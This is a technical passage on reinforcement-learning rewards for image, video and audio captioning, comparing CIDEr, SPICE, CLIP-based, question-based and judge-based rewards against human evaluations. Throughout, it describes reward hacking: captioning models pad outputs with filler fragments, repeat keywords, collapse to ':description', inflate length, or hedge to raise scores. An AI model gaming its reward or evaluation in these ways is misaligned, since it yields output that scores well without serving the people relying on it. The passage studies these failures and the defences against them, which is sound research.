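Since the penalty is a flat 45 points, the share of captions that failed the entailment test can be roughly estimated from the gap between the last two columns. The failure rate is about 23 per cent for cross-entropy, 30 per cent after CIDEr training and 17 per cent after CIDEnt training. If the classifier is right, CIDEr training made unsupported content more common in video captions too, and the penalty more than reversed the increase. But the same classifier supplied the reward, so the drop to 17 per cent needs an independent check.

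Human judges compared captions from two models at a time for 250 videos, without knowing which model had written which. On relevance to the video, the CIDEr-trained model won 21.6 per cent of the comparisons with the cross-entropy model and lost 13.6 per cent. The CIDEnt model won 18.4 per cent (46 videos) against the CIDEr-trained one and lost 11.6 per cent (29 videos). The rest were ties. Neither comparison showed a difference in readability. On a second dataset, YouTube2Text, the CIDEnt model was again ahead on relevance, by 13.6 to 8.4 per cent, although its CIDEr score was slightly lower (88.6 against 89.4). This is better evidence for the added term than the SPIDEr study offers, because the judges compared models with and without the term.

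People preferred the CIDEr-trained model to the cross-entropy one, even though its captions failed the entailment test more often. A likely reason is that the test also fails captions that are true. The classifier compares a caption with human captions but not with the video, so it penalizes a correct detail that no human caption mentions as if it were a mistake. General wording is also easier to entail than specific wording. For example, the snow caption entails "an animal is outside" but not "a brown dog is outside". The entailment term may therefore further encourage vague captions. Having twenty references per video reduces this effect more than COCO's five would.

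Pasunuru and Bansal also tried other rewards. Training on SPICE alone produced long, repetitive phrases, as it had for Liu's group. Training on BLEU raised the BLEU score, but people rated the captions below those of the cross-entropy model, with or without the entailment penalty.

### Reward hacking, and human captions as a guard

Li, Chen and Liu (2019), in *Meta Learning for Image Captioning*, called the whole pattern reward hacking. They illustrated it with captions from a CIDEr-trained model that scored higher than captions people had written for the same images:

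| Model's caption | CIDEr | Human caption | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a little girl holding a cat in a of a" | 1.48 | "girl with a yellow shirt holding a small cat" | 1.39 |
| "a red fire hydrant in the snow with a" | 2.57 | "a fire hydrant and sign covered in snow" | 2.10 |
| "a street sign on a pole with a in the" | 1.21 | "a no bicycles, skates or skateboards sign on a pole" | 0.94 |
| "a bathroom with a toilet and a sink and a" | 1.80 | "a modern looking bathroom has a toilet and a sink" | 1.05 |

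Two effects overlap here. The fragments at the end add length, and the human captions lose points for including details, such as the yellow shirt, that other people left out.

Li and colleagues then compared three rewards on an UpDown model:

| Reward | SPICE | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy only) | 20.3 | 110.2 |
| CIDEr | 21.0 | 120.9 |
| CIDEr and SPICE | 21.3 | 120.4 |

They read the third row as a sign that SPICE improves grammar and content, because an abnormal ending creates an unmatched tuple. But the differences are only 0.3 and 0.5 points, and their own examples count against this explanation. The model with the combined reward captioned a bathroom "a bathroom with a toilet and a sink in a". A fragment without a noun probably gives the parser nothing to make a tuple from, so it doesn't affect the SPICE score. Counting the end token fixes such endings more directly.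 The group also noted that SPICE can itself be hacked, because it doesn't penalize repeated tuples.

Their conclusion was that no metric covers everything people want from a caption, so the human captions should stay in the training loss. Adding the two losses together is the simplest way to do that, but they objected that the combined step goes in a direction that may suit neither objective. They borrowed a technique called meta-learning, which looks for parameters from which one further step would do well on each of several tasks. Here $L_1$ is a loss on human captions, and $L_2$ is the reinforcement loss with CIDEr plus SPICE as the reward. Each training step first makes a trial update for each loss separately,

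$$\theta'_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta), \qquad i = 1, 2,$$

and then changes the actual parameters according to the losses at those two trial points:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \big(\lambda L_1(\theta'_1) + L_2(\theta'_2)\big).$$

With $\lambda$ set to 0.1, the reward still had most of the weight. The loss $L_1$ also includes human captions of other images. It falls when the model gives the right caption a higher probability than a frozen cross-entropy model does, and gives a mismatched caption a lower probability.

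| Training | CIDEr | SPICE | SPICE, relations only | R@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human captions only ($L_1$) | 110.2 | 20.3 | 5.6 | 55.6 |
| Reward only ($L_2$) | 120.4 | 21.3 | 5.8 | 38.9 |
| Both losses added | 119.3 | 21.2 | 5.6 | 42.6 |
| Meta-learning | 121.0 | 21.7 | 7.4 | 56.9 |

The meta-learned model kept the whole CIDEr gain and recovered the recall that the reward-only model had lost. Its bathroom caption became "a bathroom with a toilet and a sink and a shower", which replaced the fragment with a correct object. It was also the most accurate of the four models about relations, such as actions and positions.

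The recall result is less independent of training than it looks, because R@1 here ranks the test images by the probability that a captioning model gives the caption for each, and $L_1$ trains the model to make that probability high for the right image and low for others. A separate retrieval model would have been a harder test. Li's group used no human judges and did not count bad endings after meta-learning, so the evidence that human captions in the loss removed the fragments is a few printed examples.

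## Rewards from image-text models and language models

The rewards described so far all depend on captions that people wrote. Even the retrieval terms of 2018 worked only when added to CIDEr, because they do not penalize bad English. From 2022 on, researchers tried to remove human captions from the reward, starting with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image.

OpenAI released CLIP in 2021. One of its two encoders turns an image into a list of numbers and the other does the same for a text. OpenAI trained the pair on 400 million images with their captions from the web, so that the lists for a matching image and caption point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between the lists therefore measures how well a caption $c$ fits an image $I$, and a metric called CLIP-S rescales it:

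$$\text{CLIP-S}(I, c) = 2.5 \, \max\big(\cos(I, c),\, 0\big).$$

An ordinary COCO caption has a cosine of about 0.30 and a CLIP-S of about 0.76. As a reward, CLIP-S seemed likely to remove CIDEr's bias toward typical wording, because it needs no references and can reward any detail in the picture, even one that no reference mentions. It also agrees better with human ratings than CIDEr does.

### CLIP as the only reward

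Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, trained a Transformer captioning model with cross-entropy and then with SCST, using CLIP-S as the reward in place of CIDEr. The captions became more specific but much less readable. For a view of a rainy airport, the CIDEr-trained model produced "a window of an airport with planes on the runway". The CLIP-trained model's caption mentioned rows of planes, a terminal window and fog, then repeated the window and ended in "motion position area motionn". Its caption for cyclists in a street ended in "motion stance p".

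CLIP was trained only to tell matching captions from mismatched ones. Web captions are seldom scrambled, so this training did little to make CLIP sensitive to word order, and it can score a string of loosely relevant words higher than a sentence. A captioning model trained to raise CLIP's score can therefore end its captions with such words, much as models trained on CIDEr end theirs with "with a". In both cases the added words raise the score without informing the reader.

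Cho's group repaired this by teaching CLIP some grammar. They took human captions and damaged copies of them, in which they had repeated, removed, inserted, swapped or shuffled words at random. A small network on top of CLIP's text encoder learned to give the probability $g(c)$ that a caption was one of the undamaged ones. The text encoder trained along with it, while still practising its original matching task. The new reward was

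$$R(I, c) = 2 \, \text{CLIP-S}(I, c) + g(c).$$

Suppose a garbled caption has a CLIP-S of 0.86 and a readable one 0.79. If the readability score $g$ is 0.10 for the first and 0.95 for the second, their rewards, computed as $2 \times \text{CLIP-S} + g$, are 1.82 and 2.53. The reward no longer compares a caption with the references for its image, but it still depends on human captions to keep the generated captions readable.

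The table gives the results on the Karpathy test images. A CLIP model does the ranking for R@1, and human captions reach 29.5.

| Reward | CIDEr | R@1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy only) | 110.3 | 21.8 |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 20.9 |
| CLIP-S | 11.2 | 42.5 |
| CIDEr and CLIP-S | 124.6 | 24.4 |
| CLIP-S and grammar | 71.0 | 35.8 |

CLIP matched the garbled captions to their images far more accurately than it matched human captions. This measure is similar to the reward, so it is weak evidence about whether people could use the captions. Adding CLIP-S to CIDEr changed little, probably because CLIP-S varies within a narrow range. Training with the CLIP reward raised CLIP-S by only about 0.10, while CIDEr differences between models are often larger.

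Human judges compared captions for 50 images from outside COCO, with ten people answering each question. Overall, they preferred the model trained with CLIP-S and grammar rewards in 51.0 per cent of comparisons and the CIDEr-trained model in 30.8 per cent, although the first model scored 54 points lower on CIDEr. Its lead over the cross-entropy model was much smaller, at 49.0 to 41.8 per cent, and the two were nearly tied on relations between objects (44.6 to 44.2). Cho and colleagues describe the preference as strong on all criteria, which holds for the comparison with CIDEr training. With about 500 answers per question from only ten people, the overall lead over the cross-entropy model could be due to chance.

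### Why self-critical training collapses on CLIP

In the second stage of SCST, only the reward keeps captions readable, because nothing else in the objective keeps the model close to the language it learned from people. CIDEr does this tolerably well because scrambled words match few of the references' longer n-grams, but CLIP-S hardly falls when a caption's grammar gets worse.

In *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization*, Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues (2024) trained a captioning model by SCST with CLIP-S as the reward. Afterwards its CIDEr score was 1.1, and an automatic grammar check accepted 2.6 per cent of its captions. PAC-S, a version of CLIP-S whose network had further training on cleaner captions, did less harm as the reward, but one caption still began "A rusted rusty rusty rusty rusty rusty rusty scissors". The decline set in at once,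 since the best version of the PAC-S model, chosen by a metric that also uses the references, came from the first epoch of SCST.

Their remedy starts from an objective that subtracts a penalty for moving away from the cross-entropy model. If $p_*$ is that starting model and $p_\theta$ the model in training, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_\theta}\big[r(c, I)\big] - \beta \sum_c p_\theta(c) \ln \frac{p_\theta(c)}{p_*(c)}.$$

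The sum, known as the KL divergence, is zero when the two models agree. It grows when the new model often produces captions that the old one considered improbable. The best possible model under this objective has a simple form,

$$p(c) = \frac{1}{Z} \, p_*(c) \, e^{r(c, I)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A caption can gain probability only in proportion to what it had at the start. Take a garbled caption that scores 0.865 and a readable one that scores 0.758, with $\beta = 0.2$. The better score multiplies the garbled caption's odds by $e^{0.107/0.2} = 1.7$. If it began a million times less probable than the readable one, it is still nearly 600,000 times less probable. Plain SCST corresponds to $\beta = 0$, where the higher score wins however absurd the caption.

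Moratelli's group did not optimize this objective by reinforcement learning. Their method, DiCO (Direct CLIP-Based Optimization), has the model produce five captions for an image by beam search, and the CLIP-based metric picks the winner $c_w$. The training loss is

$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left( \beta \ln \frac{p_\theta(c_w)}{p_*(c_w)} - \beta \sum_{i=1}^{4} \gamma_i \ln \frac{p_\theta(c_i)}{p_*(c_i)} \right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

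Each fraction compares a caption's current probability with its probability at the start. The weights $\gamma_i$ add up to 1 and are larger for losers that scored much worse than the winner. The loss falls as the winner's fraction grows relative to the losers' fractions, but the push to widen this gap weakens as the gap grows. With $\beta = 0.2$, once the difference between the logarithms reaches 20, the push is under 4 per cent of its initial strength. Under SCST, it stays at full strength as long as samples keep scoring higher than the greedy caption.

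This table is for the group's largest image encoder on the Karpathy test images.

| Training | CIDEr | CLIP-S | R@1 | Captions that passed the grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 126.6 | 0.758 | 27.7 | not reported |
| SCST on CLIP-S | 1.1 | 0.865 | 43.3 | 2.6% |
| DiCO on CLIP-S | 82.6 | 0.837 | 46.5 | 95.4% |
| SCST on PAC-S | 51.1 | 0.805 | 46.7 | 72.6% |
| DiCO on PAC-S | 89.1 | 0.812 | 50.9 | 94.3% |

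DiCO scores somewhat lower on CLIP-S, but CLIP matches its captions to their images more easily. It still loses about 40 points of CIDEr, partly because its captions contain details that the references lack. Larger values of $\beta$ kept CIDEr above 100 but lowered the CLIP scores. With CIDEr itself as the reward, DiCO reached 144.2 against 143.3 for SCST, so the restraint did not lower the score there.

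People then compared pairs of captions, choosing which was more helpful to somebody who cannot see the image and which was more correct. With ties counted as half to each side, they chose the SCST model trained on PAC-S over DiCO 44.6 per cent of the time for helpfulness and 40.6 per cent for correctness. They chose Cho's model with the grammar term over DiCO 41.3 and 36.7 per cent of the time, and Cho's model without it 11.2 and 17.9 per cent. The study did not include a CIDEr-trained version of DiCO's own model, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer the CLIP reward to CIDEr.

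Moratelli and colleagues also trained a reward model on human ratings of about 50,000 captions, following the method that had worked for chatbots. Using this model as the reward lowered CIDEr to 57.9 and R@1 to 24.7, both below the cross-entropy model's scores. They blame the drop on the small number of ratings.

### Asking another model for a grade

By 2025, large vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, could describe a picture in several paragraphs, and developers were using such descriptions as training data for further models. Five references of ten words each are not enough to judge whether a page-long description is good. The usual training method had also changed to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several captions for an image and weights each by how far its score lies above or below the group's average, much as Luo's 2020 variant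 of SCST does. GRPO also typically includes a penalty for diverging from the starting model, like the one in Moratelli's objective.

Another vision-language model can score the captions. In *CapRL*, Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an Alibaba model with 3 billion parameters, with two such judges. UnifiedReward gave higher scores to short captions, which they attribute to its own training on the short captions common in image-generation data. The captions shrank during training until the model produced only ":description". When Qwen2.5-VL-3B was the judge, it favored long captions, and the captioning model learned to write long passages that had little to do with the picture.

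### Questions for a model that cannot see

Xing and colleagues replaced the judge with a question-answering test, reasoning that a good caption should let someone who cannot see the image answer questions about it. For example, a language model with no access to the image can say what color the frisbee is if the caption mentions a "red frisbee".

A large vision-language model writes multiple-choice questions for each image. A question stays only if a smaller one answers it correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. This removes questions that a reader could answer from general knowledge or from their wording. About 75,000 images remained after this filtering.

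During training, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters reads the caption and answers $N$ questions drawn from those for the image. The reward is its share of correct answers,

$$R(c) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{answer}(c, q_k) = \text{correct answer to } q_k\big].$$

The code shuffles the options for each draw because language models favor some positions in a list. With only one draw per caption, this bias made the reward noisy, and results improved with more draws, up to about four.

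Xing's group evaluated the captions with Prism, a test in which a text-only model answers questions from eleven benchmarks using the caption alone.

| Model | Reward in training | Average Prism accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | none | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | UnifiedReward as judge | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B as judge | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | questions (CapRL) | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | none | 48.3 |

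The small model caught up with one 24 times its size. But a large gain on Prism is to be expected, as CIDEr gains are after CIDEr training, because Prism works the way the reward does and uses a fine-tuned version of the model that answered questions during training. A better test is whether the captions are useful for something else. When the researchers rewrote the captions for one set of a million images and trained another vision-language model on them, it averaged 59.9 over twelve benchmarks, compared with 57.1 with the original captions.

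### Verbosity and the length limit

Adding a sentence to a caption never lowers a question-based reward unless the sentence misleads the reader. Each extra detail might answer a question, and the captioning model doesn't have the questions in advance, so its best policy is to mention everything.

The group's follow-up deals with this directly. Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *CapRL++*, extended the method to video and found that, without a control on length, captions kept growing during training until more than 30 per cent of them ran into the length limit and broke off. They added two terms to the reward:

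$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + \alpha R_{\text{format}} + \beta R_{\text{len}}.$$

$R_{\text{acc}}$ is the share of correct answers. $R_{\text{format}}$ applies to videos and checks that the time stamps in a caption are valid and in order, since training on the questions alone might have made the model worse at a format it already followed. $R_{\text{len}}$ is 1 for captions of up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), then falls linearly to 0 at 3,072. With $R_{\text{len}}$, caption length settled in a stable range, and accuracy on the video benchmarks was about the same with shorter captions.

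The threshold of 2,048 tokens is about 1,500 words, so the term stops runaway growth but still lets a model pad a 300-word caption to 1,000 words. CIDEr-D instead set a target length of about ten words, which a caption could reach by adding filler. Neither rule measures whether the added words are useful.

On videos, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 47.5 on Prism, compared with 41.2 before training and 46.0 for a 235-billion-parameter model. A separate check against reference descriptions showed a drawback. Recall is the share of the reference's content that the caption covers, and precision is the share of the caption's content that the graders accept.

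| Test set | Recall, before | Recall, after | Precision, before | Precision, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-1K | 33.4 | 45.4 | 89.4 | 82.3 |
| CaReBench, actions | 23.9 | 40.6 | 81.5 | 70.5 |
| CaReBench, objects | 29.9 | 54.8 | 80.3 | 70.6 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the lower precision partly to occasional hallucinations and partly to true details that the references don't mention. Both explanations are plausible, and the second is CIDEr's old difficulty with details that only one person noticed. On Dream-1K, the researchers tried to allow for these details with denser references and looser matching, but precision still fell by seven points, so some of the drop is probably real error.

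### Separate scores for completeness and correctness

The questions cover only part of a long caption, and the model isn't penalized for errors in the rest. In the training curves of *CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a question-based reward keeps rising while the captions become less correct in the later stages. CIDEr likewise rewarded a false caption when it scored the whale in the swimming pool at 192.5, but here the false statements are in sentences that the reward doesn't cover.

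Tang's group also tested the published CapRL model. It scored 66.91 on their hallucination measure, where a lower score means more hallucination, compared with 67.77 for the model it started from. It also scored lower on seven of nine datasets. They call this a significant increase in hallucination, but the difference is less than one point. Yang's group found the reverse on another benchmark, where their training raised the factuality of image captions from 79.3 to 80.5 and their coverage from 59.3 to 73.7. For still images, the question-based reward added a lot of detail to captions without clearly changing their accuracy.

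CCCaption scores the two qualities separately. For completeness, four different vision-language models write questions about the image, and a filter keeps a varied set of about ten, because questions from a single model tend to miss the same parts of the picture. A judge model answers them from the caption. For correctness, the procedure runs in the other direction: it splits the caption into at most five short statements, and a judge that sees the image scores each from 0 to 1. The final reward is

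$$R = 0.05 \, R_{\text{comp}} + 0.95 \, R_{\text{corr}}.$$

The correctness score needs a large weight to have any influence, because hallucinations are rare and the score therefore differs little from one caption to the next. Training also samples a question less often once nearly every caption answers it correctly, since the question no longer separates good captions from bad.

Tang's group trained Qwen3-VL-2B with both rewards and with each alone. These are the results on OCRBench, a benchmark about reading text in images.

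| Reward | Questions answered from the caption | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.16 | 82.32 |
| Completeness only | 47.90 | 81.93 |
| Correctness only | 40.45 | 83.55 |
| Both | 55.34 | 83.09 |

With correctness as the only reward, the captions lost almost ten points of useful content, as expected, since a model can avoid mistakes by claiming less. Rewarding only completeness did not improve completeness here, although it raised both scores on a chart benchmark. Across all nine datasets, training on both rewards raised the share of questions answered from 50.05 to 52.80 and correctness from 70.19 to 70.57, a very small gain given that correctness had 95 per cent of the weight. The judge for correctness is also the model from which training started, so if that model mistakes a jug for a cup, the judge is likely to score the mistake as correct.

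### Comparing captions claim by claim

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) compares its method with training on grades from a strong judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which scores the whole caption from 0 to 10. Training on these grades quickly reduced hallucinations, but the captions became much shorter and left out more of the important facts, particularly when the judge had no reference caption. A single grade doesn't show whether a caption has become more accurate or only more cautious.

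In the claim-by-claim version, the judge receives the image, the model's caption and a reference caption that Gemini has also written. It lists the $D$ points on which the two captions differ and checks each against the image. Either caption can be right, or both, or neither, so the reference only suggests where to look. The judge records the type and severity of every error, such as a wrong count or an omitted detail. If $E_A$ is the sum of the severity weights for the model's errors, $E_B$ the same for the reference, and $W$ the largest weight, two rewards are available:

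$$R_{\text{actor}} = 1 - \frac{E_A}{W D}, \qquad R_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{E_A - E_B}{W D}.$$

Suppose there are four differences, and errors are weighted 1, 2 or 3 by severity. The model's caption has one error of weight 3 and one of weight 1, and the reference has one of weight 2. Then $R_{\text{actor}} = 1 - 4/12 = 0.67$ and $R_{\text{rel}} = 0.5 - 0.5 \times 2/12 = 0.42$. In practice, the relative reward kept captions longest and omissions low. The actor-only reward steadily reduced hallucinations without a large increase in omissions.

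The method contains several defenses against gaming:

- If the judge finds no differences, the caption gets a neutral reward and not the maximum, so that a short, noncommittal caption can't win by giving the judge nothing to dispute.
- Repeating content counts as an error, and so does hedging where the image is clear.
- A further penalty shrinks the reward exponentially once phrases such as "possibly" or "might be" exceed an allowance that depends on the caption's length.

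A captioning model can game a reward by hedging only when a judge checks the caption's claims for truth. Hedging doesn't help with CIDEr, because "possibly a dog" has less n-gram overlap with the reference captions than "a dog".

The main test of omissions and hallucinations uses 160 images with human captions, but Gemini still finds and counts the errors. So Gemini generated the references, supplied the training reward and graded the result. On a public captioning benchmark, *ClaimDiff-RL* reports scores above Gemini's own for counting objects, spatial relations and recognizing scenes, which are harder to explain by bias in Gemini's grading.

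### Which of the old faults came back

The incentive to end captions in "with a" has largely disappeared, because those two filler words don't help a model answer questions or check claims. The closest modern equivalent is a video caption that breaks off at the length limit because it is too long.

Captions that fit many images returned in a more extreme form with ":description", which fits every image. Rewards built on specific questions or claims discourage vagueness better than an overall grade does, because a caption that says little fails most of the questions, but they encourage longer captions. Whether a reward produces terse or padded captions seems to depend on the judge and on how heavily the reward penalizes omissions, which is why Xing's two judges led the same model in opposite directions.

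Incorrect content has been the hardest fault to remove from captions. CIDEr rewarded a likely guess at the end of a sentence, and a question-based reward similarly favors guessing at details that a question might cover. Tang's correctness term and the claim-by-claim check both address this, but each relies on a model that can make the same errors as the captioning model.

It is unclear how the variety of captions has changed. GRPO still maximizes an average score, which favors a single best caption for each image, and only the penalty for moving away from the starting model counteracts this. Xing and colleagues argue that training without references allows a wider range of captions than imitation does, but their main experiments measure how informative a caption is rather than how much captions for the same image differ.

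## What human judges found, and how evaluation changed

Captioning models scored higher than people on CIDEr before anyone had trained one to optimize it. Chen and colleagues found that human captions on the COCO server scored 85.4 against five references per image and 91.0 against forty. In the first COCO captioning challenge, in the spring of 2015, the top five entries scored between 88.6 and 94.3 against five references. Human captions ranked eighth against five references and sixth out of sixteen against forty. Vinyals and colleagues, who report these rankings, built the entry that came first.

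### The judges in the 2015 challenge

The challenge also collected about 255,000 human judgements of 15 entries, with human captions and random ones mixed in. The judges were Mechanical Turk workers, all native English speakers in the United States. The table compares human captions with the best result among the five entries the judges ranked highest.

| Question | Human captions | Best entry |
|---|---|---|
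| At least as good as a human caption | 63.8% | 27.3% |
| Passes for human-written | 67.5% | 32.2% |
| Correctness (1 to 5) | 4.84 | 4.15 |
| Detail (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 2.83 |

Human captions score only 63.8 per cent in the first row because the workers were comparing one person's caption with another's. The winning entry scored ten per cent higher than human captions on CIDEr, but the workers judged its captions as good as a human one less than half as often as they did for captions written by people.

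Anderson and colleagues correlated the metrics with the judges' answers to each question. CIDEr correlated strongly with correctness (0.81) but not clearly with detail (−0.21, which could easily be chance), and detail was one of the things people did better. BLEU-4 had a correlation of −0.63 with detail, so entries with higher BLEU-4 scores tended to have less detailed captions. SPICE was the only metric that ranked human captions first and the only one that picked the judges' top five entries.

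These correlations come from sixteen data points, one of which, the human captions, is an outlier. CIDEr's low overall correlation of 0.43 may be due in good part to that point. *CLIPScore* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP-S, warns that a correlation over the twelve systems researchers now use is easy to inflate by accident. In its simulation, a meaningless metric reached an average correlation of 0.91 through repeated tries. SPICE is less open to this objection because Anderson's group fixed its design before scoring the COCO entries.

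CIDEr agreed with human ratings of single captions much less than the raters agreed with each other. On a set of rated Flickr photographs, its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.44, compared with 0.73 between raters. With five references per image, as on COCO, it picked the machine caption that people judged better in 64.6 per cent of the PASCAL-50S pairs. It reached 72 per cent in Vedantam's original test, but with 48 references.

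### Rating the CIDEr-trained models

By 2021, human captions stood 250th on the COCO leaderboard. In *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021) rated human captions alongside those of four strong models. They used 500 Karpathy test images with five captions each, shuffled so that the raters didn't know the source of each caption. One rater scored each caption and a second checked the scores. The four raters were co-authors of the paper, and their agreement was high (a kappa of 0.86 for precision and 0.82 for recall, where 1 is perfect).

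Precision is how accurate the caption is, and recall is how much of the important information in the picture it covers. Both are scored from 1 to 5. The total is their average, minus penalties for bad English, wordiness and offensive remarks about people. The penalty is 0.1 points for a slip that software could fix, such as "a otter", and at least 0.5 for a broken sentence.

The raters corrected any wrong detail before they scored recall, so that one mistake didn't count twice. For a picture of an otter with two frisbees, "there is something on something" is true but vague, so it gets 5 for precision and 1 for recall, an average of 3. "A dog on the beach with two pink and yellow frisbees" has the wrong animal but averages higher, at 4, with 3 for precision and 5 for recall.

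UpDown was trained only with cross-entropy. The other three models are Transformers that were pretrained on millions of captioned images before training on COCO, and all three finished with CIDEr optimization.

| Captions from | Precision | Recall | Total | CIDEr | SPICE | CLIP-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.82 | 4.35 | 4.56 | 111.5 | 23.7 | 0.791 |
| VinVL-large | 4.54 | 3.97 | 4.25 | 141.8 | 26.4 | 0.784 |
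| VinVL-base | 4.47 | 3.95 | 4.21 | 138.4 | 25.6 | 0.779 |
| Unified-VLP | 4.35 | 3.77 | 4.06 | 128.5 | 24.3 | 0.771 |
| UpDown | 4.29 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 110.7 | 21.0 | 0.746 |

CIDEr ranks the four models in the same order as the raters did, but it ranks human-written captions next to last, about level with UpDown's. The raters scored the human captions 0.68 points above UpDown's. BLEU, ROUGE and SPICE also rank human captions below at least three of the models. CLIP-S, which uses the image, ranks human captions first, but by a very small margin.

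One photograph shows a burst fire hydrant and a rainbow in its spray. The caption "A red fire hydrant spewing water on a street" has a CIDEr score of 139.2, and replacing "spewing" with "spraying" raises it by 66 points to 205.2. The raters gave both versions 5 for precision and 3 for recall, since neither mentions the rainbow. The human caption does mention it and got 5 for both, but its CIDEr score is 120.5, lower than either of the others.

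The ratings also show that, whatever the reason, these models rarely produced unfinished captions, such as those ending in "with a". VinVL-base lost an average of 0.001 points for fluency, or about half a point over all 500 captions, so at most one can have been a broken sentence. VinVL-large can have had no more than five. The human captions contained more errors in English than those of any of these models.

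The comparison favours the human captions. COCO contains captions from careless workers, some of whom added words like "very nice" to reach the required eight words. Kasai's group therefore drew a new human caption for the 13 per cent of images where the first would have scored below 4.0, so the human score reflects a reasonably careful writer rather than the average COCO worker. This probably doesn't change the ranking, though. The discarded captions would have had to average about 2.2 to erase the human lead of 0.31 over VinVL-large.

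The study doesn't isolate the effect of CIDEr training, because UpDown differs from the others in much more than its reward. Isolating it requires human judgments of the same model before and after the CIDEr stage, and such comparisons are scarce. In Pasunuru and Bansal's video study, judges found the CIDEr-trained captions somewhat more relevant than the cross-entropy ones. In Luo's test, people picked out the right image slightly less often after CIDEr training. The other human studies in earlier sections, including Guo's and the one for SPIDEr, compare different remedies or rewards.

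### Why the agreement breaks down

In Kasai's data, the correlation between a machine caption's CIDEr score and its rating is 0.33. If the relation is roughly linear, a caption two standard deviations above average on CIDEr should be only about 0.66 standard deviations above average in the ratings. The rest of its CIDEr advantage comes from other things that raise the score, such as the right length or the verb the references happen to use.

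CIDEr's errors do limited harm when the metric is used only for evaluation. They are scattered over thousands of captions and largely cancel in a test-set average, as long as they are unrelated to which system wrote the caption. Training on CIDEr removes that condition. The reward reinforces whatever raises the score, whether that is a better description or just a length that happens to score well, so the errors all begin to shift scores in the same direction and no longer cancel.

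Training also leads the model to produce kinds of captions that were not available when the metric was tested. Vedantam's judges never compared a caption ending in "with a" to another caption, and Guo's cross-entropy models produced none. After the CIDEr stage, nearly half the captions had such endings. A larger validation study on the older captions would have missed this problem too.

SPICE also became less reliable, though the models in Kasai's table were trained with CIDEr as their reward. It ranked human captions first in 2015 but fourth out of five in 2021. Including the human captions lowers the metrics' correlation with the ratings, from 0.30 to 0.21 for SPICE and from 0.33 to 0.23 for CIDEr. Kasai and colleagues conclude that a field should update its metrics regularly as models get stronger.

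### Audio captioning

One neighbouring field, audio captioning, did change its ranking metric. Its task is to describe a sound recording in a sentence, and it took its metrics directly from image captioning. According to IRIT's *Automated Audio Captioning*, a web page by a French computer science laboratory, the yearly DCASE challenge on sound recognition has included a captioning task since 2020 and uses SPIDEr as its main ranking metric. In this challenge, SPIDEr is the average of CIDEr-D and SPICE, which is half the sum that Liu's group used as a reward. The challenge recordings last 15 to 30 seconds, and each has five captions of 8 to 20 words, according to DCASE's *Automated Audio Captioning* (2023).

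Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Audio Captions Be Evaluated with Image Caption Metrics?*, tested whether the borrowed metrics worked. They print a reference, "Paper crackling with female speaking lightly in the background", and three candidates:

| Caption | BLEU-1 | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Young woman speaking with crinkling noise" | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0 |
| "Wind blowing lightly followed by a female speaking" | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
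| "Wind blowing lightly followed by a female speaking and in the" | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.44 |

The first caption is correct but scores lowest. The third adds three meaningless words to the second, which raise the CIDEr score by more than half and leave the SPICE score unchanged. This is the same problem as the "with a" endings, in a different medium.

Zhou's group first asked people to rate captions from 1 to 4, but the raters agreed poorly. The group then switched to pairs, with four people choosing the better of two captions for the same recording, and collected 3,421 pairs from the AudioCaps and Clotho datasets. The captions came from people and four systems. One system copied the human caption of the most similar training recording. Two were ordinary neural models, one with attention and one without. The last was the attention model after further training by reinforcement learning, which had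 come second in a recent DCASE challenge that used CIDEr and SPICE.

On Clotho, the judges ranked the copying system first, then the attention model, then the simpler model, and the reinforcement-learning system last. They therefore preferred the model from before reward training to the one from after. This comparison covers only one system on one dataset, but the researchers had little reason to bias the result, since three of them had helped build the system that came last. The copying system scored lowest on SPICE.

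The remedy has two parts. Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning, gives the average similarity $s(c)$ between a caption and its references. A second model, the error detector, estimates the probability $P_{\text{err}}(c)$ that the caption is faulty. Their metric, FENSE, is

$$\text{FENSE}(c) = \begin{cases} s(c)/10 & \text{if } P_{\text{err}}(c) > 0.9 \\ s(c) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

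To train the detector, the group deliberately damaged good captions by adding endings such as "and a", repeating an event ("music plays followed by music playing"), or removing a verb or a conjunction. On 723 machine captions that the group had labelled by hand, 96.8 per cent of the captions the detector flagged were faulty. It caught 76.4 per cent of the faulty ones, so about a quarter still receive no penalty.

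The next table gives the percentage of pairs in which each metric chose the same caption as the judges.

| Metric | AudioCaps, two machine captions | AudioCaps, all pairs | Clotho, two machine captions | Clotho, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | 49.1 | 59.7 | 48.9 | 56.3 |
| CIDEr | 61.2 | 71.0 | 56.0 | 63.2 |
| Sentence-BERT alone | 73.6 | 79.6 | 66.9 | 71.8 |
| FENSE | 84.6 | 85.3 | 72.8 | 75.7 |

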